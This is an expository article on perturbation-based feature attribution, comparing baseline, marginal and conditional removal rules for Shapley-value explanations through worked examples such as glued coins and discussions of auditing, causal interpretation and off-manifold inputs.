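# True to the Model or True to the Data: What Perturbation-Based Explanations Should Describe

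## How a feature is removed from a model's input

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of features (such as a loan applicant's income and age, or the pixels of a photograph) and returns a number, such as the probability that the applicant will default or that the photograph shows a goldfish. An attribution method takes one input, the *explained input*, and gives each of its features a number, the feature's *attribution*, which should measure how much that feature contributed to the output.

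Many methods compute these numbers by removing some features, running the model again and recording how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 such published methods in *Explaining by Removing*, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used.

A trained model, though, is a function with a fixed number of slots, and most models cannot run with a slot empty. Nobody can hand a ten-feature model nine features. To remove a feature is therefore to replace it, and somebody has to decide with what. That decision is the *removal rule*. (There are ways around it. Some early methods trained a separate model for every subset of features, but then, as Covert and colleagues point out, the predictions on partial inputs no longer come from the model under explanation.)

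In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that how a feature is removed is often the most consequential modelling choice in the best-known group of these methods. They trace much of the disagreement between explanations to this choice.

### Three removal rules

In this section, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input being explained, $S$ is the set of features that stay, and $x_S$ are their values. $X$ is a random input from the data. The *value function* $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ remain. A removal rule specifies how to compute $v$ from $f$, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three rules as the most popular.

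Under *baseline removal*, every removed feature takes a fixed value from some reference input $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\text{rest}})$$

The reference might be all zeros, the mean of each feature, or flat grey for an image. This method needs only one run of the model per set $S$, which is a large part of its appeal. However, the reference is somewhat arbitrary, and the attributions depend on it heavily. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zeros as the reference. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the dataset codes male as 0, and −10 if it codes male as 1, although the model's predictions are the same in both cases. Using the mean as the reference removes the dependence on coding, but it compares the man with somebody who is half male and half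 female.

*Marginal removal* swaps the single reference for draws from the data, and makes those draws without regard to the kept features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

In practice, marginal removal replaces the removed features' values with those from a row of the dataset, leaves the kept features unchanged, and runs the model. It repeats this for many rows and averages the outputs. Each row acts as a reference, so marginal removal is baseline removal averaged over references from the data, as Chen and colleagues note. Taking all the removed values from the same row preserves any correlation among the removed features but breaks their link with the kept ones.

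*Conditional removal* preserves that link:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here the method averages the model's output only over inputs that match the explained input on every feature in $S$. An analyst with a large table of binary features could do this by filtering the rows. Continuous features rarely match exactly, so the analyst then needs another statistical model to estimate what values the removed features would take.

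Suppose the input being explained is a person who weighs 120 kg, and the method keeps weight and removes body mass index. Marginal removal fills in the index of a random person, so it sometimes pairs 120 kg with an index of 18, which would require a height of about 2.6 metres. Conditional removal draws the index only from people who weigh 120 kg.

Covert and colleagues also list drawing a feature's value uniformly from its range, filling it in with a generative model, and blurring. They argue that blurring does not fully remove anything, because the blurred image still depends on the pixels it was meant to remove. A blurred mountain, for example, is still recognisable as a large smudge. But most of the debate in the literature is about marginal and conditional removal, with baseline removal as a simple variant of the marginal rule.

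### The competing names

Different authors have named these rules several times over:

| Removal rule | Value function $v(S)$ | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})$ | single-reference; default values; Baseline Shapley (BShap) |
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$ | interventional; off-manifold; unconditional; Random Baseline Shapley (RBShap) |
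| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$ | observational; on-manifold; Conditional Expectations Shapley (CES) |

Much of the confusion comes from SHAP itself. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP by conditional removal. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that the features are independent, which turns the formula into the one for marginal removal. KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose algorithm, therefore follows a different rule from SHAP's definition, and the results can differ when features are correlated. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tabulate the value function that each method proposes alongside the quantity that its algorithm approximates.

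Two of the names are easy to misread. "Interventional", which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still pairs with "observational", refers to changing the model's input values, not the person they describe. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves the word "causal" for methods that try to account for causes in the world. "Joint marginal" is used in two ways. Covert and colleagues use it for draws that keep the removed features together, which is marginal removal as defined above, but the "joint-marginal" variant in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) draws each removed feature separately, as if all of them were independent. "Baseline", "marginal" and "conditional" are safer words because they refer only to where the replacement values come from.

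### From the value function to attributions

A value function gives a number for every set $S$ of features, and with 30 features there are over a billion sets, too many to show. The usual way to summarize these numbers with one per feature is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as a way for a group of players to share what they earn together.

Chen and colleagues explain it with a company. Let $v(S)$ be the day's profit when the employees in $S$ turn up for work. Imagine the employees arriving one at a time, in random order, and credit each of them with the change in profit at the moment they walk in. An employee's Shapley value is that credit averaged over every possible order of arrival. Put features in place of employees and the model's expected output in place of profit, and the attribution of feature $i$ out of $n$ is

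$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are only two orderings, and each counts for half.

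The attributions always add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Under marginal or conditional removal, this is the prediction for the explained input minus the model's average prediction, so Shapley values explain why that prediction differs from the average.

Shapley values are popular partly because a theorem shows that no other way of dividing the total satisfies a certain short list of reasonable properties. But the theorem takes $v$ as given. It doesn't determine which removal rule should produce $v$, and each rule yields its own "unique" answer. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that because there are many possible value functions, the uniqueness result is meaningless for explaining models.

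Researchers also use removal to grade explanations. A *deletion score* is the fall in a model's output when one removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, often summed over successive removals. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a version for images that deletes pixels from the most important downwards, plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction deleted, and takes the area under the curve. A sharp early drop leaves a small area, so a low score in this version means a large fall. Deleted pixels need replacement values, so a deletion score needs a removal rule just as an attribution does. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value, which is baseline removal. They decided against blurring for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

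### Inputs that could not occur

Real data take up very little of the space of possible inputs. For example, nearly every way of colouring a grid of pixels black and white looks like static rather than a handwritten digit. The region where realistic data lie is the *data manifold*, and an input outside it is *off-manifold*.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, make this more exact. Suppose that the $n$ features all depend, apart from a little noise, on a smaller number $d$ of hidden variables. Then a data point can move in only $d$ directions and still look like data, and the features obey $n-d$ constraints of the form

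$$\Psi_k(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$$

The manifold is the set of points that satisfy all the constraints on the data. Marginal removal takes some feature values from one point and the rest from another, and the combined point will generally break those constraints.

Kumar and colleagues give an example of a dataset with two normally distributed features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a third computed from them, $X_3 = X_1 X_2$. Suppose the explained input is $(1, 2, 2)$ and the method removes the third feature. Marginal removal takes a replacement from another row, perhaps −0.5, and runs the model on $(1, 2, -0.5)$. No row of this dataset could have those values, because 1 times 2 is not −0.5. Almost every other draw also produces an impossible row. Conditional removal always puts the 2 back, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ determine $X_3$.

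The problem is easy to see with images. Frye and colleagues take a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, keep some of its pixels, and fill in the rest from other images in the collection. A marginal calculation would feed the model inputs like these, and the five examples they print are patchworks that nobody would write. Baseline removal often leaves the manifold too, for example by putting a flat grey rectangle in a photograph. Conditional removal stays on the manifold by definition, at least when the analyst has the conditional distribution right.

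### Two coins

The whole disagreement fits into an example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. There are two binary features that are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. One can picture two coins glued together so that they always land the same way up. The only inputs that ever occur are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

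so the second coin is an *unused feature*: its value never changes the output, whatever the first coin shows. The explained input is $(1,1)$. The model's output there is 1 and its average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two features.

The value function has four entries under each rule:

| Features kept | $v(S)$, marginal removal | $v(S)$, conditional removal |
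|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal and conditional removal differ only in the third row, where feature 2 is kept at 1 and feature 1 is removed. Under marginal removal, the first coin is tossed again and shows 0 or 1 equally often, so the output averages 1/2. Conditional removal takes into account that the second coin shows 1, which means the first must also show 1, so the expected output is 1.

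That single entry changes both attributions. Under marginal removal,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac12) + (1-\tfrac12)\big] = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(\tfrac12-\tfrac12) + (1-1)\big] = 0$$

and under conditional removal,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac12) + (1-1)\big] = \tfrac14, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac12) + (1-1)\big] = \tfrac14$$

In each line, the first term in the brackets is for the ordering in which the feature comes first, and the second is for the ordering in which it comes last. Under conditional removal, the first coin in an ordering gets all the credit because its value determines the other coin's value. Averaging over the two orderings then splits the credit evenly.

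(Baseline removal gives $(1, 0)$ if the reference is $(0,0)$, and $(0, 0)$ if the reference is $(1,1)$, where there is no difference left to explain. The average of the two is $(1/2, 0)$, the marginal answer, as it should be.)

Both calculations have drawbacks. The marginal one must run the model on $(1,0)$ to find $v(\{1\})$ and on $(0,1)$ to find $v(\{2\})$, but the glued coins never produce either input. This seems harmless for $f = x_1$, because the formula gives the model's output at those points. But a model trained only on the data would have seen no examples there.

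The conditional calculation uses only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and it gives half of the credit to a feature the model does not use. It therefore fails the *dummy property* for $f$, which requires that an unused feature receive an attribution of zero. Janzing and colleagues point out that this does not contradict Shapley's theorem, because the dummy condition in the theorem applies to $v$, and under conditional removal $v$ changes from 1/2 to 1 when feature 2 is added.

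If the coins are not glued together, the two rules agree. The second coin carries no information about the first, so the odd entry in the table drops from 1 to 1/2 and both rules give $(1/2, 0)$. The same holds for any model with independent features, because conditioning on the kept features does not change the distribution of the removed ones. Dependence between features can make the rules disagree, but it does not always. For the model $x_1 + x_2$ and glued coins, both rules give $(1/2, 1/2)$. Sarpong and Commey's claim that the rules agree only when features are independent is therefore too strong.

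### What the dispute is about

Both pairs of numbers are calculated correctly, but researchers disagree about which pair explains the prediction. Those who favour marginal removal say that the second coin should get no credit because it did not affect the output, and some support this with a causal argument about the model's inputs. Those who favour conditional removal answer that the model's behaviour at $(1,0)$ is irrelevant to a prediction about data in which $(1,0)$ never occurs, and that the two coins are equally informative. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave the dispute its slogan.

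Practitioners have not settled on either marginal or conditional removal. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, use marginal removal by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional removal as the standard in the field.

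The slogan also conflates two separate questions, whether an explanation may use inputs that could never occur and whether it should describe the model or the world that the data came from. Someone might care only about the model and still object to judging it by its output at an impossible input such as $(1,0)$.

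## The case for describing the model's response to any input

The dispute began when Lundberg and Lee treated the marginal values their software computed as approximations to the conditional values in SHAP's definition, so the obvious way to improve SHAP was to approximate better. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) tried to do so in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* by accounting for the dependence between features.

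Janzing and colleagues argued that a closer approximation to the conditional expectation makes the explanation worse, because the definition itself is wrong. In their view the shortcut, marginal removal, is the correct way to drop a feature whether or not the features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi criticised conditional removal at about the same time, as did Merrick and Taly (2019) in *The Explanation Game*. A year before SHAP appeared, Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, built a method that randomly replaces inputs. Janzing and colleagues say that work contains all of their own ideas, at least implicitly.

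SHAP's developers came round. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that SHAP's original authors later adopted the marginal value function because of its causal interpretation, and that it now dominates recent work. The documentation of SHAP's tree explainer says that its marginal option follows "the rules dictated by causal inference", and cites Janzing and colleagues. (The software uses that option by default only if the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise it relies on counts of how many training examples went down each branch of the trees.)

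### Observing a value and setting it

The causal argument depends on the difference between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. A low barometer reading often comes before rain, but nobody can make it rain by pushing the needle down. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do-operator* to express this difference. $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average of $Y$ in the cases where $X$ is observed to be $x$, and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the average of $Y$ if somebody sets $X$ to $x$.

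Janzing and colleagues begin with three variables, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, which all influence an outcome $Y$ and which share a hidden common cause. How does $Y$ change, on average, if somebody sets $X_1$ to $x_1$? The ordinary conditional expectation gives the wrong answer. Cases in which $X_1$ happens to equal $x_1$ also tend to have unusual values of $X_2$ and $X_3$, and those values influence $Y$ too. There is a "backdoor path" from $X_1$ back to the common cause and forward again to $Y$ through the other two variables. Holding $X_2$ and $X_3$ fixed blocks the path, and Pearl's backdoor formula then averages over them:

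$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\; p(x_2, x_3)\; dx_2\, dx_3$$

The weights are $p(x_2, x_3)$, the joint distribution of the other two variables. With $p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1)$ instead, the integral would be the ordinary conditional expectation. Because only $X_1$ is set by hand, the formula breaks the dependence between $X_1$ and the other variables but keeps the dependence between $X_2$ and $X_3$.

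That is the procedure for marginal removal, but applying it to a prediction seems to need a causal diagram of the world, because features influence one another and sometimes the thing being predicted causes the features, as when a model predicts a disease from its symptoms. Janzing and colleagues avoid needing this diagram by separating two things that usually share a name. The *true feature* $\tilde X_j$ is a property of the object, such as the applicant's actual income. The *input* $X_j$ is the number in the program's $j$-th slot. The two are normally equal because somebody has copied the income into the form, but only the inputs cause the output. The output $Y$ is the number the program returns, not whether the applicant later defaults.

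Now suppose that somebody sets the inputs in $S$ to the values $x_S$. This cuts the link between those inputs and the true features, and it does nothing else. The people in the population stay as they were, and the remaining inputs still copy their true features, so those inputs keep their usual joint distribution. The output is $f$ applied to the whole list, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

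The right-hand side is the value function for marginal removal. The derivation doesn't assume that the features are independent. It also doesn't require a theory of how income, age and default affect each other, though predicting what would happen if the applicant's income really rose does.

In the two-coin example, setting the second input to 1 leaves the first input at whatever the first coin shows. This is why the marginal value is 1/2 and the conditional value is 1. The coins can never land as $(0,1)$ because they are glued together, but anyone can enter $(0,1)$ into the model because its inputs can be set separately.

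*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) similarly finds that *partial dependence plots* show *natural direct effects* on a model's output. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one input varies and the others keep the values they have in the data. A natural direct effect is the effect of changing one input while every other variable stays at the value it would have had anyway. If changing that input would also alter other features in the world, the natural direct effect leaves out the effect of those alterations.

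### Which input the program uses

Datta and colleagues motivate this kind of answer with a hypothetical moving company that uses a program to screen job applicants. The program's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are strongly correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. Which of the two the program relies on matters legally, because the company could defend using lifting ability as a business necessity.

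An analyst finds that the program approves 20% of women. He replaces the gender entry in every woman's file with a random one, and the approval rate stays the same. When he randomizes lifting ability instead, the rate rises by 20%. He concludes that lifting ability has more influence than gender on the women's results. Some of the altered files describe unlikely people, but the analyst needs them because he can't tell whether the program is responding to gender or lifting ability when the two are correlated.

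Datta and colleagues then tested this on real data. They trained four kinds of model to predict income from US census records and arrest history from a survey of young people, once with gender among the inputs and once without. The correlation between gender and the model's output barely changed. For logistic regression on the census data, it was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without, while the influence of gender under random replacement fell from 0.036 to 0. The fall to 0 was guaranteed, because changing a value that the program never receives cannot change its output. The small change in correlation is more informative, because it shows that correlation could hardly be used to distinguish a program that receives gender from one that doesn't. Correlation isn't the same as conditional removal, but both reflect the information that gender carries about the output, regardless of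 which inputs the program got it from.

When Datta and colleagues changed one input at a time, no single input had any influence on the result for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined in the census data. For example, if a program approves only people who are old and rich, changing only the age or only the income of someone young and poor makes no difference. The researchers therefore replaced whole sets of inputs at once and used Shapley values to divide the effects among the inputs. They drew the replacements for each set together, from their joint distribution, which makes this marginal removal in the sense used here.

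### Why an unused feature should get zero

Under marginal removal, an unused feature always gets an attribution of zero, and the proof takes one line. Let $i$ be the unused feature, and let "rest" stand for the features that are neither $i$ nor in $S$. Adding $i$ to the kept features changes the value function by

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_S, X_i, X_{\text{rest}})\big] = 0$$

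The two runs of the model differ only in slot $i$, which never affects the output, so every term in the Shapley value of $i$ is zero. Merrick and Taly prove this for replacements drawn from any distribution, as long as the draws don't depend on the kept values.

This cancellation isn't guaranteed under conditional removal, where $v(S)$ is the average output over everyone who matches the explained input on $S$, and $v(S \cup \{i\})$ is the average output over the smaller group who also match on $i$. These groups can have different average outputs even though the model ignores $i$.

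As the two-coin example showed, Shapley's theorem still holds under conditional removal because its dummy condition is about $v$. But Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the axioms appeal to people because they seem to guarantee something about $f$: an input that the model ignores gets zero, and inputs that the model treats alike get the same attribution. Under conditional removal, the axioms hold only for $v$, which mixes the model with the data. Sundararajan and Najmi say the axioms then have no natural interpretation. That goes a little far, since the dummy condition on $v$ does have a plain meaning, which is that a feature that never adds information about the output gets zero. But a reader of the explanation probably expects a guarantee about the model alone.

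They also argue that conditional removal fails *linearity*, the requirement that the attributions for a sum of two models be the sums of the attributions for each. But they explain one model with only the feature $y$ on the list, the other with only $x$, and the sum with both. If both features are on the list throughout, the attributions add up: $x$ and $y$ each get 11.25 for the first model, 2 for the second and 13.25 for the sum. The example shows instead that conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists, including ones that the model ignores.

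Suppose the program returns the first coin. If the explanation lists only that coin, the coin gets the full 1/2. If it also lists the second coin, which is glued to the first, the first coin's share drops to 1/4. With a hundred coins glued together, each gets 1/200, although the program still reads only the first. A company could exploit this to hide its program's reliance on gender, by adding columns that are correlated with gender but that the program ignores. Under marginal removal, the first coin gets 1/2 however many coins are listed.

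Merrick and Taly show a mild version of this with the moving company. In their data, 10% of applicants are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not, and 50% are men who are. The program hires every man and no women, so its average output is 0.9. The explanation is for a man who is a good lifter, for whom the output is 1. Marginal removal attributes the whole difference of 0.10 to being male. Conditional removal attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to being a good lifter, which makes a purely sexist rule look as if it were based partly on lifting ability. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite mistake, where a company keeps a sensitive feature out of its model and an explanation credits that feature anyway.

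Sundararajan and Najmi also found that unused features received credit in a real dataset. It has ten measurements on each of 442 diabetes patients, including age, sex, body mass index and blood pressure, which are used to predict how far the disease has progressed a year later. They fitted a *Lasso* model, a kind of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Only three features had nonzero coefficients: body mass index (399), blood pressure (4.9) and one of the blood serum measurements (291). Conditional removal still gave nonzero attributions to the seven features the model didn't use, while baseline removal gave them zero.

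This example clearly shows that the problem occurs in practice, with about the simplest model possible. It doesn't show how much of the credit comes from real dependence between the measurements, because Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional averages by matching patients, and having so few patients can produce such credit by itself.

### Compared with whom

Marginal attributions depend on more than the model, because the replacement values have to be drawn from some distribution. Merrick and Taly's second program for the moving company hires only men who are good lifters. It treats its two inputs the same way, and the applicant has a 1 for both. Yet marginal removal gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to being a good lifter, because 90% of the applicants are male and only half are good lifters.

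Merrick and Taly call this an artifact of the input distribution. Janzing and colleagues, discussing a similar example from Sundararajan and Najmi, see nothing wrong with it. The attributions are supposed to explain why the output differs from its average, and a value further from its own average contributes more to that difference. If nearly all applicants are male, being male does little to distinguish this applicant from the average. That seems right, but it means that "true to the model" is shorthand, because a marginal explanation describes the model's response to a particular set of substitutions that somebody has to choose.

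Merrick and Taly advise choosing the comparison group deliberately. In their example, a model estimates a 0.28 risk of default for a loan applicant it would reject. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, whose average estimate is 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each get an attribution of 0.00. When the comparison is with accepted applicants, whose average is 0.05, the attributions are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts has the largest attribution in both cases. The second comparison is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

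A poor choice of substitute values can make one feature's attribution dwarf all the others. When Merrick and Taly drew replacements uniformly from each feature's full range for a model that predicts high incomes, capital gains got an attribution of −0.79 and no other feature got more than 0.04 in either direction. The person being explained had no capital gains, and neither did over 90% of the people in the data. But a uniform draw almost never produces an exact zero, so the method was comparing this person with hypothetical people who nearly all had capital gains. So although Merrick and Taly are willing to run a model on unrealistic inputs, they don't consider all such inputs equally worth testing.

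### Tests on linear models

Janzing and colleagues wanted numerical evidence too. They used linear models, $f(x) = a_0 + \sum_j a_j x_j$, because there the right answer seems easy to read off. The difference between the prediction and the average prediction is

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = \sum_j a_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

with one term for each feature, and they took $a_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the true attribution of feature $j$.

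In the first test, they simulated three correlated, normally distributed features, set the first coefficient to zero and drew the others at random. They repeated this 1,000 times with new coefficients, correlations and explained inputs, and compared the marginal and conditional Shapley values with the true attribution. A second version had ten features, three of them with a coefficient of zero. They also used a real dataset of 10,299 smartphone motion recordings with 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicts one from the other three, and explained a random prediction. They computed the marginal values with the shap package and the conditional values with shapr. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) still describes these packages as the usual tools for the two tasks.

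Marginal removal gave attributions closer to the true ones in all of these tests. In the simulations, it was most precise mainly for features with a coefficient of zero.

For a linear model, keeping feature $j$ instead of replacing it changes the marginal value function by $a_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, whichever other features are kept. The marginal Shapley value therefore equals that expression, as Lundberg and Lee had already noted for independent features. Janzing and colleagues measured each method's error against this value, so marginal removal could make only sampling errors, and the comparison was almost bound to favor it. Someone who thinks that correlated features should share credit would reject that standard rather than the methods that depart from it.

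The tests show that the two kinds of attribution differ on ordinary sensor data as well as in the glued-coins example. The tests' standard also has some appeal, since a person who had never heard of Shapley values would probably explain a linear model this way. But that appeal rests on an intuition about what an explanation should be, which the 1,000 runs don't strengthen.

Testing whether explanations help people would avoid this circularity. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes a large test of this kind, in which 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with explanations from several kinds of Shapley value or with no explanation. No kind made their decisions more accurate, though explanations did make participants more confident. The study therefore supports neither marginal removal nor its alternatives.

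### Why anyone would ask about unrealistic inputs

Suppose one program returns the first coin, another returns the second, and a third returns their average. While the coins stay glued, all three give the same output. Conditional removal runs them only on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so it gives all three the same attributions, $(1/4, 1/4)$. Marginal removal gives $(1/2, 0)$, $(0, 1/2)$ and $(1/4, 1/4)$, respectively. The programs' outputs can differ if the glue fails, so anyone who expects it to fail needs to know which program they have.

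In practice, correlations between features do break, because the data a model meets in use differ from its training data. According to *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020), many of the faults that people can diagnose by interpreting a model involve such shifts. Its example is the pattern that pneumonia patients who also have asthma are unlikely to die. If this is because hospitals treat asthmatics more intensively, a model that relies on the asthma entry will be dangerous in a hospital that uses it to decide whom to treat. Asthma and intensive care went together in the old records, and the danger comes from how the model responds to asthmatics who don't receive that care.

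Some unrealistic inputs come from mistakes. Datta and colleagues list detecting wrong entries in a person's file among the benefits of explanation. A slipped decimal point can produce a combination of values that no real person has, and the program will still return a decision. Attackers create other unrealistic inputs deliberately, and Janzing and colleagues open their paper with image classifiers that fail after changes that look minor to a human. An explanation that covers only realistic inputs is of little help in understanding either kind of failure.

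Auditors perhaps have the best reason to describe the model's response to any input, because they want to know what a program does with the information it gets. In Datta and colleagues' arrest data, a man they call Mr. Z had no history of drug use or smoking, but the model predicted a history of arrests. Race, age and gender were the most influential inputs. Because random replacement had broken the correlations between race and the other inputs, Datta and colleagues could say that the model was using race itself.

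Such an audit may clear a program that discriminates through a stand-in for race or gender. Datta and colleagues agree that leaving a sensitive feature out of the inputs is not enough to prevent discrimination. They still replace inputs at random, but measure each input's influence on the gap in outcomes between groups. In the income model, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men and women. An auditor can therefore find a stand-in without attributing influence to inputs the model does not use, but only if they choose to measure the gap.

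### Behaviour that training never fixed

Training on the glued coins teaches a model what to return for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. It places no direct constraint on the other two inputs. Say that the model returns 0 and 1 on the real inputs, as it should, and that it returns $a$ for $(1,0)$ and $b$ for $(0,1)$. The marginal attributions at $(1,1)$ are then

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 - a + b}{4}$$

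For the program that returns the first coin, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the formula gives $(1/2, 0)$ as before. But a flexible model could have almost any $a$ and $b$. If it returns 101 for $(1,0)$ and 0 for $(0,1)$, the attributions are 25.5 and −25. These are supposed to explain an output of 1 from a model that has returned only 0 or 1 on real data. According to Sarpong and Commey, Aas and colleagues raised this kind of objection when they argued that marginal removal evaluates a model at points that never occur in the data and gives highly correlated features implausibly large attributions. Experiments have since looked for such errors in trained models.

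Proponents reply that $a$ and $b$ are still facts about this program. Training may have left them to chance, but afterward they are as fixed as the other two outputs, and anybody can check them by running the program. If a second training run gives a different $a$, it has produced a different program, and the two programs should get different explanations. An auditor who saw 25.5 and −25 would have good reason to be alarmed, because this program returns 101 on some input.

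Realistic inputs alone also can't reveal how much each coin contributes, which is what the attributions are meant to measure. Measuring this requires changing one coin and leaving the other alone, and when the coins are glued together, any such change produces an input that never occurs. Conditional removal avoids those inputs but doesn't separate the two contributions.

This reply seems right as far as it goes. If the question is what the program does, its behaviour on strange inputs is part of the answer, even if nobody intended it. It is less clear that a single number per feature is a good way to report that behaviour. Suppose the model returns 101 for $(1,0)$ and 100 for $(0,1)$. The formula depends only on the difference between these outputs, so the attributions are $(1/2, 0)$, the same as for the harmless program that returns the first coin. The value function does reveal the strange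 behaviour, since $v(\{1\})$ is 51 and $v(\{2\})$ is 50.5, but these large values largely cancel when they are averaged into the Shapley value.

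## The case for querying the model only on realistic inputs

A model trained on the glued coins can return 101 for $(1,0)$ and still be right about every toss, because the coins never land that way. Frye and colleagues, Aas and colleagues, and the statisticians Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch regard such outputs as accidents of training that distort explanations of real predictions. They disagree with auditors, who treat the 101 as a finding about the program, and want explanations to rely on inputs that could occur.

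### Four models with the same record

Four models of the coins each return 0 for $(0,0)$ and 1 for $(1,1)$, so they agree on every toss that will happen. They differ only at the two impossible inputs, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The last model, $k$, is just a list of outputs.

| Model | Output at $(1,0)$ | Output at $(0,1)$ | Marginal attributions at $(1,1)$ | Conditional attributions at $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
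| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | $(1/2,\ 0)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | $(0,\ 1/2)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 0 | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ |
| $k$ | 10 | 0 | $(2.75,\ -2.25)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ |

The marginal numbers come from the earlier formula for a model with arbitrary outputs at the two impossible inputs. On real data, $k$ always equals the value of the second coin, yet that coin's attribution is −2.25 when it shows 1. Baseline removal does no better, giving attributions of $(5.5, -4.5)$ for $k$ with $(0,0)$ as the reference.

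No number of tosses could tell these models apart. Statisticians say in such cases that the data do not *identify* the function. Frye and colleagues show that this happens whenever the features obey constraints. The glued coins obey one, $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, and adding any multiple of it to a model changes nothing on real inputs. So for any number $c$, the model

$$x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

has the same record as $x_1$. Its marginal attributions are $\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2},\, -\tfrac{c}{2}\big)$. Any two numbers that add up to 1/2 are therefore the marginal explanation of some model that makes no mistakes on the data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a similar construction for data spread along the diagonal of a square, and concludes that SHAP explanations there are not informative about how the model treats the data.

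Proponents of marginal removal can again answer that different programs should get different explanations. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) partly supports them, since it says that users and regulators may care how a deployed model performs on hypothetical cases off the data manifold, though it also grants that one may not want to penalize a model for failing to extrapolate. The proponents' answer shows that the marginal numbers correctly describe each program. But every explanation by removal compares the prediction with the output for other inputs, and the two sides disagree about whether anybody needs the comparison with $(1,0)$.

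The disagreement matters in practice when someone retrains a model. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves that if two models' outputs differ little on average over real data, their conditional explanations are also close. Their marginal explanations can still differ by any amount. Those are guaranteed to be close if the average difference stays small when it also covers spliced inputs, which combine values from different rows. For the two coins, that means giving a quarter of the weight to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

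Miroshnikov and colleagues worked at a US lender, and US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. A lender that retrained its model every month could make the same decisions each month but give different reasons for them. Miroshnikov and colleagues still recommend marginal removal when one has to explain the model itself.

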